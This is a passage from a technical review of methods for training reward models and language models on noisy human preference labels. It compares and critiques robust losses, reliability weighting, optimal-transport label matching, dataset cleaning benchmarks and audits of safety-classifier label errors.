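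The experiments are better evidence. Bukharin and colleagues tested R3M on three simulated robots with several kinds of simulated teacher. One drew its labels from a Bradley–Terry model at temperatures of 1 to 3. Another was short-sighted and, in the most extreme version, gave each step only 30% of the weight of the next. They report that R3M beat standard training on every robot with every kind of teacher. A DPO version of R3M also beat ordinary DPO with Llama-2-7B on dialogue and summarisation, both with the original labels and with some labels flipped at random.

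The short-sighted teacher makes structured errors, so its results are some evidence that R3M helps with more than random noise. However, labels drawn at a temperature of 1 follow exactly the noise model that the ordinary loss assumes. Any improvement at that temperature can't come from finding wrong labels, and may instead come from the cap making minority votes harder to memorise.

### RE-PO: reliability scores for annotators

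Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, estimate a reliability η for each annotator, which is the probability that the annotator's label is correct. Their method trains a language model directly, with DPO or a similar loss. If p is the probability that the language model in training gives to the recorded preference, the probability that the label is correct is

w = pη / [pη + (1 − p)(1 − η)].

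For each batch, the method does the following:

1. Compute w for every pair.
2. Update the language model on the loss −w log p − (1 − w) log(1 − p), which treats w as a soft label.
3. Move each annotator's reliability a tenth of the way towards the average w of that annotator's labels in the batch.

Suppose an annotator has a reliability η of 0.9. If the model gives the recorded preference a probability p of 20%, w is 0.69. If p is 1%, w is 0.08. The gradient weight is w − p, so the second label has a weight of 0.07, compared with 0.99 in ordinary DPO. This is the same gradient as in UDPO with a flip rate of 1 − η. RE-PO's contribution is to learn that rate separately for each annotator.

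The difference w − p is positive whenever an annotator's estimated reliability, η, is above 0.5, so a suspicious label from a mostly reliable annotator loses its influence but is never reversed. The model learns the opposite of what an annotator chose only when η falls below 0.5. This contradicts Cao and colleagues' statement that a low w turns the update towards the opposite preference.

They tested RE-PO with four losses on pairs built from UltraFeedback prompts. These datasets don't identify annotators, so they used one reliability value for all pairs. The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares answers with reference answers. The rates are adjusted for that model's bias toward long answers. CPO is similar to DPO but also raises the probability of the preferred response.

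| Loss | Mistral-7B, standard | With label smoothing | With RE-PO | Llama-3-8B, standard | With label smoothing | With RE-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 28.5 | 29.7 | 35.5 | 40.8 | 41.3 | 44.1 |
| IPO | 30.8 | 29.7 | 32.9 | 43.6 | 40.3 | 48.3 |
| SimPO | 28.3 | 26.5 | 30.4 | 44.5 | 48.1 | 46.9 |
| CPO | 26.3 | 28.5 | 27.6 | 35.9 | 35.3 | 40.1 |

RE-PO improved on the standard loss in all eight comparisons, by 1.3 to 7.0 points. Robust DPO, which needs the flip rate in advance, scored 28.1 with Mistral and 37.3 with Llama, below ordinary DPO. But RE-PO's 7-point lead over DPO on Mistral shrank to between 1.6 and 4.9 points when Cao and colleagues changed the starting reliability from 0.9 or the step size from 0.1.

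MultiPref, a set of human preferences from 227 identified annotators, is a more realistic test because it was used with its original labels, including any errors the annotators made. RE-PO raised DPO's win rate from 28.8% to 31.8% with Mistral and from 36.7% to 41.1% with Llama, and the gains were similar with a different judge.

Some of the labels that RE-PO rates as unlikely to be correct are plainly wrong. In one example, the task was to give the topic of a text as a single number. The response labeled as preferred gave the right number but then added made-up questions and answered some of them incorrectly. The other response gave the right number and a short explanation. RE-PO estimated a 3.7% probability that this label was correct.

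A theorem in *RE-PO* states that the reliability estimates converge to the true values from any starting point, but it assumes that the language model already predicts the true preferences. In a test with a small model, Cao and colleagues added synthetic noise to one annotator's labels, and the estimates closely followed the true reliability. This held both with that annotator alone and with a second annotator whose labels they left unchanged. On MultiPref, however, most annotators' estimates moved closer to 1 as the starting value rose from 0.80 to 0.99. The estimates therefore partly depend on the starting value, although a group of annotators had clearly lower scores at every starting value.

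### SelectiveRM: matching labels to similar texts

RE-PO uses the model's prediction for a pair to assess that pair's label. SelectiveRM, introduced in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), also uses the model's scores for similar texts. It works with single responses labeled good or bad rather than with preference pairs. It uses optimal transport to match the recorded labels with the reward model's predictions so that the total difference between matched items is as small as possible.

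Matching the label rᵢ of response i with the prediction r̂ⱼ for response j costs

Cᵢⱼ = ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖² + ℓ(rᵢ, r̂ⱼ),

where z is a fixed embedding of the prompt and response, and ℓ is the ordinary loss. A match is cheap if the two texts are similar and the prediction fits the label. For each batch, SelectiveRM takes these steps:

1. Predict a score for every response and compute all the costs.
2. Find the cheapest set of matches that covers a share κ of the labels, and leave the rest out.
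3. Update the reward model on the losses of the matched labels.

For example, suppose that a reward model gives each of three nearly identical answers a 90% probability of being good, but annotators marked one of them as bad. Matching the "bad" label to a prediction gives a loss of about 2.30, and matching each "good" label gives a loss of 0.11. If κ is two thirds, SelectiveRM drops the "bad" label. When no two texts in a batch are similar, the lowest-loss match for each label is the prediction for its own text, and SelectiveRM becomes small-loss selection.

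Pan and colleagues tested SelectiveRM on HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about harmful responses. They turned the ratings into two classes, flipped 20% of the training labels and trained a small network on fixed embeddings. They measured R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average label. SelectiveRM raised R² from 0.087 to 0.308 on HelpSteer, from 0.395 to 0.461 on UltraFeedback and from 0.642 to 0.772 on PKU-SafeRLHF. SelectMix, the image method that mixes only suspicious examples, scored fairly close to SelectiveRM, at 0.270, 0.453 and 0.741 respectively.

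Similarity between texts seems to add little. A version of SelectiveRM that ignored the embeddings but still left out some labels achieved 83–87% of the full method's gain. As described, however, this version could match a label with the prediction for any text, so it could not learn which texts are good. The version that Pan and colleagues ran must have differed from that description.

### What the 38.97% for HH-RLHF measures

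To choose κ, Pan and colleagues estimate the share of wrong labels with Cleanlab, an open-source program that compares recorded labels with a classifier's predictions and flags those that look wrong. They give these estimates for five datasets:

| Dataset | Source of labels | Responses | Flagged | Estimated noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 118,251 | 1,702 | 1.44% |
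| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 1,013 | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | Language model | 97,816 | 5,957 | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 125,334 | 38.97% |
| SHP (Stanford Human Preferences) | People | 355,456 | 169,809 | 47.77% |

Pan and colleagues report no human check of the flagged labels, so 38.97% is only the share that Cleanlab flagged, and the true error rate could be higher or lower. If annotators share a bias and the classifier learns it, Cleanlab will miss the resulting errors.

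The two high figures may also come from treating comparisons as ratings. In HH-RLHF and SHP, people chose between two responses. The better of two poor answers counts as preferred, but a classifier that reads it alone may correctly label it bad. If the quality of the two responses in each pair were independent and every comparison were correct, the best possible classifier of single responses would still disagree with 25% of the labels. HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF have ratings of individual responses, which avoid this problem.

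Pan and colleagues used these three datasets as nearly clean ground truth and did not test SelectiveRM on the two they estimate to be the noisiest, so its performance on real preference errors at those error rates is unknown.

### CleanRM: adding a few clean labels

Noisy labels alone generally don't determine flip rates that vary from one response to the next. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to SelectiveRM, therefore adds a small set of clean labels. For each response x, a second network estimates μ(x), the probability that annotators mark it as bad if it is good, and ν(x), the probability that they mark it as good if it is bad.

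1. Use the estimated rates to convert each noisy label r, which is 0 or 1, into (r − ν) / (1 − μ − ν).
2. Match the converted labels with clean labels on similar texts by optimal transport, and adjust the network to lower the total cost.
3. Train the reward model on the noisy labels with the unbiased correction, using the estimated rates for each response.

With μ = 0.3 and ν = 0.1, a "good" label becomes 1.5 and a "bad" label becomes −0.17. Annotators mark 70% of the good responses of this kind as good, so the converted labels for good responses average 0.7 × 1.5 − 0.3 × 0.17 = 1. The converted labels for bad responses average 0. The converted labels therefore match the true labels on average, but not individually.

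That creates a difficulty in step 2, which matches individual labels. A converted label is never between 0 and 1, so a larger correction moves it further from every clean label it could be matched with. Estimating that there are no errors therefore appears to give the lowest matching cost. CleanRM rescales the costs within each batch, which changes this incentive, but the paper doesn't show that rescaling leads to the right error rates. Its proof uses averages over labels instead of individual labels, so the evidence for CleanRM comes from its experiments.

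Pan and colleagues set aside 5% of the training data as clean and flipped some labels in the rest. They based each response's probability of a flip on the predictions of a reward model trained on clean labels. The next table compares R² in the SelectiveRM experiments, where the stated flip rates depended only on the class, with R² under these text-dependent errors.

| Method | HelpSteer, random | HelpSteer, text-dependent | UltraFeedback, random | UltraFeedback, text-dependent | PKU-SafeRLHF, random | PKU-SafeRLHF, text-dependent |
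|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.087 | −0.187 | 0.395 | 0.383 | 0.642 | 0.652 |
| Co-teaching | 0.119 | 0.006 | 0.416 | 0.407 | 0.671 | 0.685 |
| SelectiveRM | 0.308 | 0.286 | 0.461 | 0.458 | 0.772 | 0.769 |
| TrainRef (uses clean labels) | – | 0.291 | – | 0.470 | – | 0.771 |
| CleanRM with one flip rate for all | – | 0.100 | – | 0.423 | – | 0.689 |
| CleanRM | – | 0.343 | – | 0.483 | – | 0.803 |

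If both papers flipped similar shares of labels, text-dependent errors did much more harm than random ones on HelpSteer but not on the other two datasets. SelectiveRM lost little on any of the three. CleanRM did much worse with a single rate than with a rate estimated for each response.

The clean labels improved R² by 0.03 to 0.06 over SelectiveRM, but seven of the eight other methods that used them did worse than SelectiveRM on HelpSteer and PKU-SafeRLHF. The comparison does not include a control reward model trained only on the clean 5%. The embeddings came from an existing reward model, so a small network might learn a good deal from a few thousand clean labels.

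The "few" clean labels can number in the thousands. If the training sets are as large as in the noise table, a clean set of 5% is about 1,400 labels for HelpSteer, 4,900 for UltraFeedback and 5,900 for PKU-SafeRLHF. On UltraFeedback, the gains levelled off at about 60% of the clean set, or 3% of the training data. With only 1% of the data clean and a 20% flip rate, R² stayed above 0.47. On PKU-SafeRLHF at the same flip rate, extra clean labels made almost no difference.

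The better reward models also led to safer language models. After reinforcement learning with rewards from CleanRM, Qwen3-8B gave safe responses to 79% of the adversarial prompts in HarmBench, compared with 73% for SelectiveRM and 67% for ordinary training. On the toxicity prompts in FFT, another benchmark, the figures were 52%, 43% and 29%. Like SelectiveRM, CleanRM handles only single responses, and Pan and colleagues leave preference pairs to future work.

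### Bias shared by most annotators

Randomly flipping labels is still a common test. SelectiveRM's paper presents text-dependent noise as the central problem, but the flips it describes depend at most on the class. The Bayesian non-negative reward model of February 2026 was also tested only on random flips. RE-PO's synthetic noise was random too, although its main results use the original labels. Of the methods compared here, only R3M and CleanRM were tested on artificial errors with a known structure, and neither test included a preference for long answers.

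Such a preference would mislead any method that has only the noisy labels. SelectiveRM, like the text-classification method SiDyP, compares each label with similar texts, so it would miss errors that those texts share. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that SelectiveRM could fail when errors resemble a systematic pattern.

RE-PO could also give biased annotators more weight than careful ones. Suppose most annotators favour long answers and the model has learned to do the same. On half of the pairs, everyone agrees with the model, which is 95% confident. On the other half, the model gives the longer answer an 80% probability of being better, but the careful annotators choose the shorter one. The best-fitting reliability is then 1 for the biased annotators and 0.64 for the careful ones. The next updates give the careful annotators' labels less weight, although those labels are the only evidence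 of the bias.

Clean labels can reveal such an error even when most of the noisy labels are wrong. If annotators mark 70% of poor long answers and 95% of good long answers as good, then μ is 0.05 and ν is 0.7. CleanRM's conversion turns a "good" label into 1.2 and a "bad" one into −2.8, so the average for poor long answers is 0, which is the correct value for a poor answer. The correction works as long as μ + ν is below 1, which means that annotators must mark good long answers as good more often than poor ones. It also needs enough clean labels on long answers to estimate the two rates.

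The experiments did not test this use of clean labels. The "clean" labels were the datasets' original ones, which for UltraFeedback came from GPT-4, so any bias in them was treated as correct. Pan and colleagues suggest getting clean labels from expert audits or repeated annotation. But if the same group repeated the annotation, any preference they shared for long answers would remain in the clean set.

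## Cleaning preference datasets before training

A developer can clean the dataset before training and then use an ordinary loss, instead of adjusting how much to trust each label during training. The developer needs a way to find bad pairs and has to decide whether to flip their labels or remove them.

### Preference strength

In *Secrets of RLHF*, Wang and colleagues looked for bad pairs using the ten reward models they had trained on HH-RLHF, each with the data in a different random order. They call a pair's average margin over the ten models its preference strength. A negative strength means the models on average score the rejected response higher.

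In one pair, a user asks how to study efficiently for a test. The annotator preferred "That's a tough one." to a paragraph of sensible advice, and the strength is −5.86. In another, the annotator preferred a refusal to an answer that gives a singer's home address, and the strength is 9.16.

To check the measure, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 relabel the validation set, sorted the pairs by strength and divided them into groups of 500. GPT-4's labels matched 95.6% of the original labels in the group with the highest strength, 54.4% in the group closest to zero and 16.4% in the lowest group. The lowest group is only about 3% of the validation set, so labels in the rest of the lowest fifth are probably wrong less often.

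Wang and colleagues then trained a separate reward model on each tenth of the training data. The two lowest tenths produced models that did worse than chance on the validation set, and the next two produced models that were about 50% accurate. After they flipped the labels in the two lowest tenths, each produced a reward model about as accurate as one trained on ordinary pairs.

This result follows partly from the selection method. The ten models learned the annotators' usual choices, so the lowest tenths consist of choices that go against those patterns. The validation labels come from the same pool of annotators, so flipping could raise validation accuracy while strengthening a bias that most annotators share. GPT-4's labels are more independent evidence, unless GPT-4 has the same bias.

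When Wang and colleagues trained on the whole dataset, they flipped the labels of only the lowest tenth of preference pairs. Without flipping, accuracy on both the original validation labels and GPT-4's labels peaked after about 4,500 steps and then declined, while with flipping it stayed stable. The reward model trained without flipping had the higher peak on the original labels but not on GPT-4's, which suggests that it had fitted some of the annotators' errors.

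### Turning preference strength into soft labels

The same team developed the idea further in a follow-up. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*, convert the strength s of each pair into a soft label σ(s). If m is the margin of the new reward model, the loss is

loss = −σ(s) log σ(m) − (1 − σ(s)) log σ(−m).

The target is 0.3% for the study advice pair, so training favours the response the annotator rejected. The target is 99.99% for the home address pair and about 50% for a pair with a strength near zero.

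This loss is lowest when m = s, so the new reward model learns to reproduce the average margin of the ten old ones. The recorded label affects the new model only through the old models, and the new model also inherits the biases they share.

Wang and colleagues used the reward models to train language models by reinforcement learning, and GPT-4-turbo compared the results with those obtained using an ordinary reward model. The table gives wins and losses out of 100 test prompts, and the rest were ties. The "required margin" method keeps the labels unchanged but requires a larger score gap for pairs with a higher strength.

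| Method | Harmful prompts | Helpful dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped labels | 66 / 10 | 20 / 20 | 53 / 42 |
| Required margin | 22 / 6 | 21 / 21 | 65 / 25 |
| Soft labels | 69 / 7 | 24 / 16 | 64 / 28 |

Correcting labels helped a lot with harmful prompts but little with helpful dialogue. On summaries, whose labels Wang and colleagues consider less noisy, the required margin, which corrects no labels, did as well as soft labels. Soft labels also won 55.3% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult open-ended questions, but the average answer grew from 338 tokens to 386, which may account for part of the gain.

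### Thirteen cleaning methods in PrefCleanBench

Neither paper compared preference strength with a wide range of other filters. Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, tested 13 cleaning methods in a benchmark called PrefCleanBench. Five ways of finding bad pairs come in two versions, one that removes the pairs and one that flips their labels:

- GPT-4o scores both responses from 1 to 10, and a pair is suspect if the rejected response scores higher.
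- Eight models trained on the dataset itself measure preference strength, and the pairs with the lowest strength are suspect.
- Six public reward models vote, and a pair is suspect if all six prefer the rejected response.
- The same six models vote, but a majority is enough.
- A language model measures how much the prompt helps it predict each response, and the pairs with the smallest difference are suspect.

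The other three methods only select data. Two of them keep 6,000 prompts, chosen for complexity or diversity, without checking the labels.

Yeh and Li applied each method to four preference datasets. They fine-tuned Llama3-8B on the preferred responses in each cleaned dataset, then trained it on the pairs with DPO. A gold reward model not used in the cleaning scored the resulting answers. The table gives the average score after removing suspect pairs, then after flipping them.

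| Method | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| GPT-4o | 6.11 / 5.77 | 4.19 / 3.99 | 6.93 / 5.75 | 5.66 / 5.30 |
| Preference strength | 6.33 / 5.25 | 3.89 / 4.11 | 6.48 / 6.13 | 6.53 / 5.21 |
| All six reward models | 6.28 / 6.84 | 4.05 / 4.02 | 3.27 / 3.20 | 5.21 / 5.37 |
| Most of the six | 7.29 / 7.01 | 4.25 / 4.03 | 8.48 / 3.18 | 6.83 / 5.46 |
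| Help from the prompt | 5.82 / 5.33 | 3.99 / 4.07 | 7.11 / 5.23 | 6.75 / 5.50 |

Removing the pairs that most of the six reward models rejected gave the highest score on every dataset. It also took fairly little compute, under six hours on four H200 GPUs for the 160,800 training pairs of HH-RLHF. Removing pairs beat flipping their labels in 16 of the 20 comparisons, and flipping beat no cleaning in only three.

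### Why removal beat flipping

Yeh and Li read 50 HelpSteer2 pairs that the majority vote had marked as suspect and 50 that it had kept. Many of the suspect pairs had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting, a vague question or a request for product descriptions without any product details. The responses tended to be generic or made up, and flipping the label cannot fix such a pair. Some of the suspect pairs had correct labels, which flipping made wrong.

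Yeh and Li, citing an earlier paper, *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* (2025), say that preference data have at least six sources of unreliability. Flipping labels addresses only one of them, an annotator choosing the wrong response. If both responses are harmful, for example, either label teaches the language model to prefer a harmful answer.

Flipping also requires more certainty than removal. If 84% of the suspect labels are wrong, flipping them leaves 16% wrong. If the suspect pairs are mostly close calls and 55% of the labels are wrong, flipping leaves 45% wrong, while removing the pairs loses little information. The results fit this account fairly well. When all six reward models had to agree that a label was wrong, flipping beat removal on two datasets and came close on the other two. When a majority was enough, removal won on all four.

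The result for PKU-SafeRLHF needs some other explanation. Flipping the pairs that most models rejected lowered the score from 6.32 to 3.18, but removing only the pairs that all six rejected lowered it almost as far, to 3.27. Removing a larger set that included those pairs raised the score to 8.48, so it is hard to see why removing only the clearest errors would halve it. The language model that scored 3.18 also won or tied 55% of GPT-4o's comparisons against the one trained on uncleaned data, which doesn't suggest a collapse. An unstable training run is one possible cause, so the score of 3.18 is weak evidence about the effect of flipping.

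Yeh and Li's explanation for why the vote did better than GPT-4o alone conflicts with their voting rule. When both responses are harmful, a single judge has about an even chance of keeping the pair, and Yeh and Li expect mixed votes to make removal more likely. Their rule makes it less likely, because a pair is removed only if at least four of the six models reject the label, which would happen only 34% of the time if each vote were an independent coin toss. The vote probably has some other advantage, such as more accurate models.

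### The conflict with the 2024 result

Wang and colleagues found that flipping the labels of the lowest-strength pairs in HH-RLHF helped, but Yeh and Li found that it lowered the score from 6.00 to 5.25. Several differences between the experiments could explain this.

Wang and colleagues flipped labels to train a reward model, but Yeh and Li used the flipped pairs to train the language model itself. They first fine-tuned the language model on the preferred responses, so each flip also trained it to imitate a response that an annotator had rejected. If the flip is a mistake, or both responses are bad, the language model learns to write bad answers, whereas a reward model only learns to rank them.

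The clearest gains from flipping labels in 2024 also came from reward models trained on only a tenth of the data, where removing the suspect pairs would have left nothing to train on. Flipping can make a harmful tenth useful, but removing it may still work better when the other nine tenths are available. Yeh and Li also measured preference strength differently, using eight DPO models instead of ten ordinary reward models.

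### Robust DPO on uncleaned data

A loss that corrects for flipped labels might make cleaning unnecessary. Yeh and Li repeated their experiment with seven alternatives to DPO, including Ray Chowdhury and colleagues' robust DPO, which corrects for random flips. The table compares robust DPO with plain DPO before and after removal by majority vote.

| Dataset | DPO, uncleaned | Robust DPO, uncleaned | DPO, cleaned | Robust DPO, cleaned |
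|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 6.00 | 4.24 | 7.29 | 5.39 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 3.66 | 4.25 | 3.79 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 4.90 | 8.48 | 6.04 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 5.81 | 6.83 | 6.16 |

Robust DPO scored lower than plain DPO on all four uncleaned datasets, and even with cleaning it scored lower than plain DPO without cleaning. On three of the datasets, cleaning raised both methods' scores by about the same amount. If robust DPO's correction had already offset the effect of the bad pairs, cleaning should have helped it less.

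These results suggest that developers cannot expect an improvement just by switching to robust DPO, but they do not show that the correction fails against random flips. Yeh and Li do not report the flip rate they assumed for robust DPO, and the true rates in these datasets are unknown. Robust DPO is identical to plain DPO when the assumed rate is zero, so a developer who tuned the rate could at least match plain DPO. Robust DPO's worse performance therefore suggests a poorly chosen rate or unsuitable training settings.

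The settings may also have favoured plain DPO over the alternatives generally. Yeh and Li list only one learning rate and one value of β, and all seven alternatives, most of which make no correction for flipped labels, scored below plain DPO on HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF.

### Filters that resemble the graders

Reward models chose the best cleaned datasets and also graded the results. The main grader was not one of the six models that voted, but if it shared their biases, it would give a language model higher scores for learning them.

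Yeh and Li repeated the grading with two other reward models. With both, majority-vote removal again improved scores on HH-RLHF, PKU-SafeRLHF and HelpSteer2, but the UltraFeedback score from one of them, QRM, was slightly lower with cleaning than without. QRM is also a smaller relative of one of the six voting models, so the check is only partly independent.

GPT-4o judged the language model trained on the majority-vote data to be at least as good as the one trained on the uncleaned data in 65% to 77% of comparisons, depending on the dataset. Ties count as successes, so two equally good models would score above 50%. Each rate is based on 200 prompts and has a margin of error of 6 or 7 percentage points. Yeh and Li report high agreement between GPT-4o's judgements and human ones on 50 examples from HH-RLHF.

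GPT-4o judged the comparisons and also cleaned the data for one of the methods, using the same scoring instructions. This could have favored that method, but on HH-RLHF the model trained on the data GPT-4o selected won or tied only 49% of its comparisons.

A bigger problem is that scores can rise for reasons other than the removal of wrong labels. Keeping only the 6,000 most complex prompts in HH-RLHF, under 4% of the data, raised the score from 6.00 to 6.72 without any check of the labels. This method also had the highest rate of wins and ties on that dataset, 76%. The majority vote also removed many pairs with poor prompts, which may explain part of its gain. The benchmark has no control that removes the same number of pairs at random.

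The gains also depend on the dataset. Yeh and Li tried majority-vote removal with four other language models. It raised all four models' scores on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, but only two models' scores on UltraFeedback and one model's score on HelpSteer2. Removing pairs by preference strength lowered Llama3-8B's score on UltraFeedback at every proportion tried, to 3.99 with 10% removed and 3.73 with 40% removed.

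None of the four datasets has verified labels, so Yeh and Li could not measure how many wrong labels each method found or how many correct ones it removed. They suggest building a benchmark with partly verified labels. They also warn that cleaning may remove minority viewpoints. A careful annotator with an unusual standard and a careless annotator can both give labels that conflict with six reward models, and removing or flipping those labels treats both annotators the same way.

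### The case for large, consistent differences

Pairs on which people are almost evenly split are harder to handle than plain labelling errors. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue for leaving such pairs out in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*. If 60% of people prefer a response, the ideal loss gives that choice a weight of 0.6 and the opposite choice 0.4, but a dataset with one judgement per pair gives the recorded choice all the weight. Collecting enough judgements to fix this would be expensive, because estimating the share of people who prefer a response to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes up to 97 judgements per pair.

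Lin and colleagues measure the resulting error as the mean squared difference between the two losses,

error = [Var(p) + (E(p) − 1)²] × E(m²),

where p is the probability that people prefer the recorded choice, m is the margin, and E and Var are the average and variance over the dataset. They conclude that the best pairs have a high p that varies little from pair to pair.

The derivation treats p and m as independent, although p = σ(m) under the Bradley–Terry model. For a single pair, the error is (1 − p)²m². It is zero when the margin m is 0, because both choices then have the same loss, rises to 0.078 at a margin of 1.28, and falls to 0.001 at a margin of 5. The derivation therefore supports preferring clear pairs to moderately close ones, but not removing exact ties. It also assumes that p is at least one half, so the recorded choice is never the minority choice.

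Their filter trains a first reward model, computes the absolute difference between the two scores of each pair, and removes the pairs with the smallest differences. These pairs tend to be hard to judge. In a test on 512 pairs from HH-RLHF, GPT-4 judged each pair 12 times. It agreed with fewer than half of the labels in the fifth of pairs with the smallest differences, and with 83% in the fifth with the largest. Because the filter ignores the sign of the difference, it would keep wrongly labeled pairs with large differences, such as the study advice pair, whose strength is −5.86.

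Lin and colleagues report that filtering improved three language models trained by reinforcement learning. They also report higher "calibrated accuracy" for the reward models, but this metric is estimated from the size of the score gaps, so it can rise when the gaps widen even if the reward models don't rank more pairs correctly.

### Learning from small-margin pairs in another way

Pang, Zhu and colleagues agree that close pairs work badly with DPO but argue against discarding them in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter—If You Train Them Right* (2026). They divided UltraFeedback into three groups by the difference between the two responses' ratings, and trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each group. Groups with larger differences gave better results. One possible reason is that when two responses are similar, DPO can lower the probability of the preferred one as well as the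 other.

Their method, MixDPO, has no connection with mixup. It works in two stages:

1. Sort the pairs by rating difference, and train with DPO on those with a difference of at least 0.5, starting with the largest.
2. Fine-tune the language model on the preferred responses of the remaining 7,387 pairs, ignoring the rejected ones.

The table compares win rates for Llama-3-8B in per cent. In the "swapped" version, Pang and colleagues exchanged the closest tenth of the pairs with the next closest tenth to simulate rating errors.

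| Method | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | AlpacaEval 2, unadjusted | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 9.4 | 16.8 | 20.4 |
| MixDPO, threshold 0.5 | 14.4 | 36.7 | 16.6 |
| MixDPO, threshold 0.5, swapped | 8.7 | 30.3 | – |
| MixDPO, threshold 1 | 6.5 | 25.5 | – |
| MixDPO, threshold 1.5 | 3.8 | 2.6 | – |

MixDPO improved both AlpacaEval 2 scores but did worse than DPO on Arena-Hard. Its advantage in the length-adjusted score disappeared after the swap or with a higher threshold. The method did better on other base models, raising the length-adjusted score from 5.1 to 7.7 with Mistral-7B and from 19.5 to 29.5 with an instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B.

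The two positions conflict less than they appear to. Lin and colleagues advise against learning a comparison from a close pair, and MixDPO does not learn one, because its second stage uses only the preferred response. If both responses are good, fine-tuning on either could help, even if the annotator's choice was close to random. The gain therefore shows that the responses are useful, but not whether the labels are. Fine-tuning on the rejected responses of the same 7,387 pairs would help to determine whether the labels contribute to the gain.

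Both approaches also discard the information that a pair was close, which helps to keep a reward model from becoming overconfident about similar responses.

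## Label errors in datasets for safety classifiers

Most datasets for safety classifiers label single texts or conversations as safe or harmful, so a developer can look for errors by comparing each text with similar ones. *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) audited five public datasets this way. Civil Comments has about two million online comments, with labels for toxicity, threats, insults and four other categories. Two other datasets come from Anthropic. One has comparisons of how harmless two conversations are, and the other has "red-team" conversations, in which people tried to get harmful answers from a chatbot. The last two, BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF, each have more than 300,000 questions with answers from a language model. The total is 11 datasets if each Civil Comments category is counted separately.

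### Estimating error rates from neighbouring texts

The method turns every text into an embedding and finds its two nearest neighbours. It assumes that all three texts have the same true label, and that annotators make independent errors at rates that depend only on that label. Let p be the true share of harmful texts, a the probability that a harmless text is recorded as harmful, and b the probability that a harmful text is recorded as safe. Then

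share of texts recorded as harmful = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a

share where the nearest neighbour is recorded as harmful too = p(1 − b)² + (1 − p)a²

share where all three are recorded as harmful = p(1 − b)³ + (1 − p)a³.

A developer can measure the three shares by counting labels, then solve the three equations for the three unknowns. For example, shares of 19%, 11.5% and 8.4% mean that 20% of texts are harmful, a is 5% and b is 25%. If the labels were perfect, all three shares would be equal. The equations also have a second solution, with the two classes swapped, which the developer can rule out only by assuming that most labels are right.

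The rates a and b fill in the transition matrix. To find individual errors, the method takes these steps:

1. Count the labels of a text's nearest neighbours.
2. Score the recorded label by how well it matches those counts. If eight of ten neighbours are labelled harmful, the label "harmful" scores 0.97 and "safe" scores 0.24.
3. Sort the texts in each recorded class by score.
4. Flag the lowest-scoring texts, using the estimated matrix to decide how many.

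The table shows the share of labels that the method corrected and the error rates it had estimated beforehand, in per cent.

| Dataset | Labels corrected | Harmless texts recorded as harmful | Harmful texts recorded as harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments, toxicity | 4.8 | 29.7 | 22.7 |
| BeaverTails | 7.0 | 15.4 | 11.1 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 4.5 | 12.5 | 10.7 |
| Anthropic harmlessness | 15.1 | 49.8 | 50.2 |
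| Anthropic red-team | 12.4 | 17.4 | 18.7 |

The average over all 11 datasets was 6.16%. The estimated error rates are much higher than the share of corrected labels, which Zhu and colleagues take as a sign that the method is cautious. But the estimated rates for Civil Comments cannot be right for the dataset as a whole. If 29.7% of harmless comments and 77.3% of toxic ones were labelled toxic, at least 29.7% of all comments would have that label, but only 14% do. The method could overestimate the rates because it counts disagreement between neighbours as error, even when their true labels differ.

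### Errors created by splitting conversations

Zhu and colleagues had converted the two datasets with the most corrections. In the harmlessness data, annotators only said which of two conversations was less harmful. Zhu and colleagues split each pair and labelled one conversation harmless and the other harmful, even if both were harmful. By the method's estimate, the resulting labels were no more accurate than coin tosses. When they kept the pairs together, the method flagged only 5.4% of them.

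Each exchange in the red-team data received the label of its whole conversation. In one exchange marked harmful, a user asks for help with a plan and the chatbot asks what kind of help is needed. Without these two datasets, the average share of corrected labels falls to 4.5%.

In *AEGIS2.0*, Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025) measured how much damage can result from copying a conversation's label to its response. Their NVIDIA dataset has 34,248 prompts and prompt–response pairs, and annotators labelled each pair as a whole. If the response is given the same label, a polite refusal to help build a bomb counts as unsafe because the request was unsafe. The researchers therefore had three language models vote on a separate label for each response in the unsafe conversations.

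They compared guard models by F1, which combines the share of flagged texts that are harmful with the share of harmful texts that the model flags. On responses from WildGuardTest, a safety benchmark, F1 was at least 0.75 with the voted labels and 0.51 with the copied labels. On a second benchmark, XSTest, it fell from at least 0.79 to 0.52. Scores for prompts, whose labels were the same in both versions, changed by less than 0.05. The errors in the copied labels follow a simple rule, which a model with 8 billion parameters evidently learned.

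### Two human checks with different results

Zhu and colleagues asked annotators to check 1,000 toxicity labels in Civil Comments that the method had flagged and 1,000 that it had not. Of the 604 errors the annotators found, 415 (68.7%) were among the flagged labels, a share the paper calls the hit rate.

That rate depends on sampling equal numbers of flagged and unflagged comments. In the full dataset, unflagged comments outnumber flagged ones by about 20 to 1. The annotators considered 41.5% of the flagged labels and 18.9% of the unflagged ones wrong. If those rates hold across the full dataset, 100,000 comments contain about 20,000 wrong labels, and the method flags 2,000 of them, or 10%. It also flags 2,820 correct labels, so changing every flagged label would make the dataset slightly worse.

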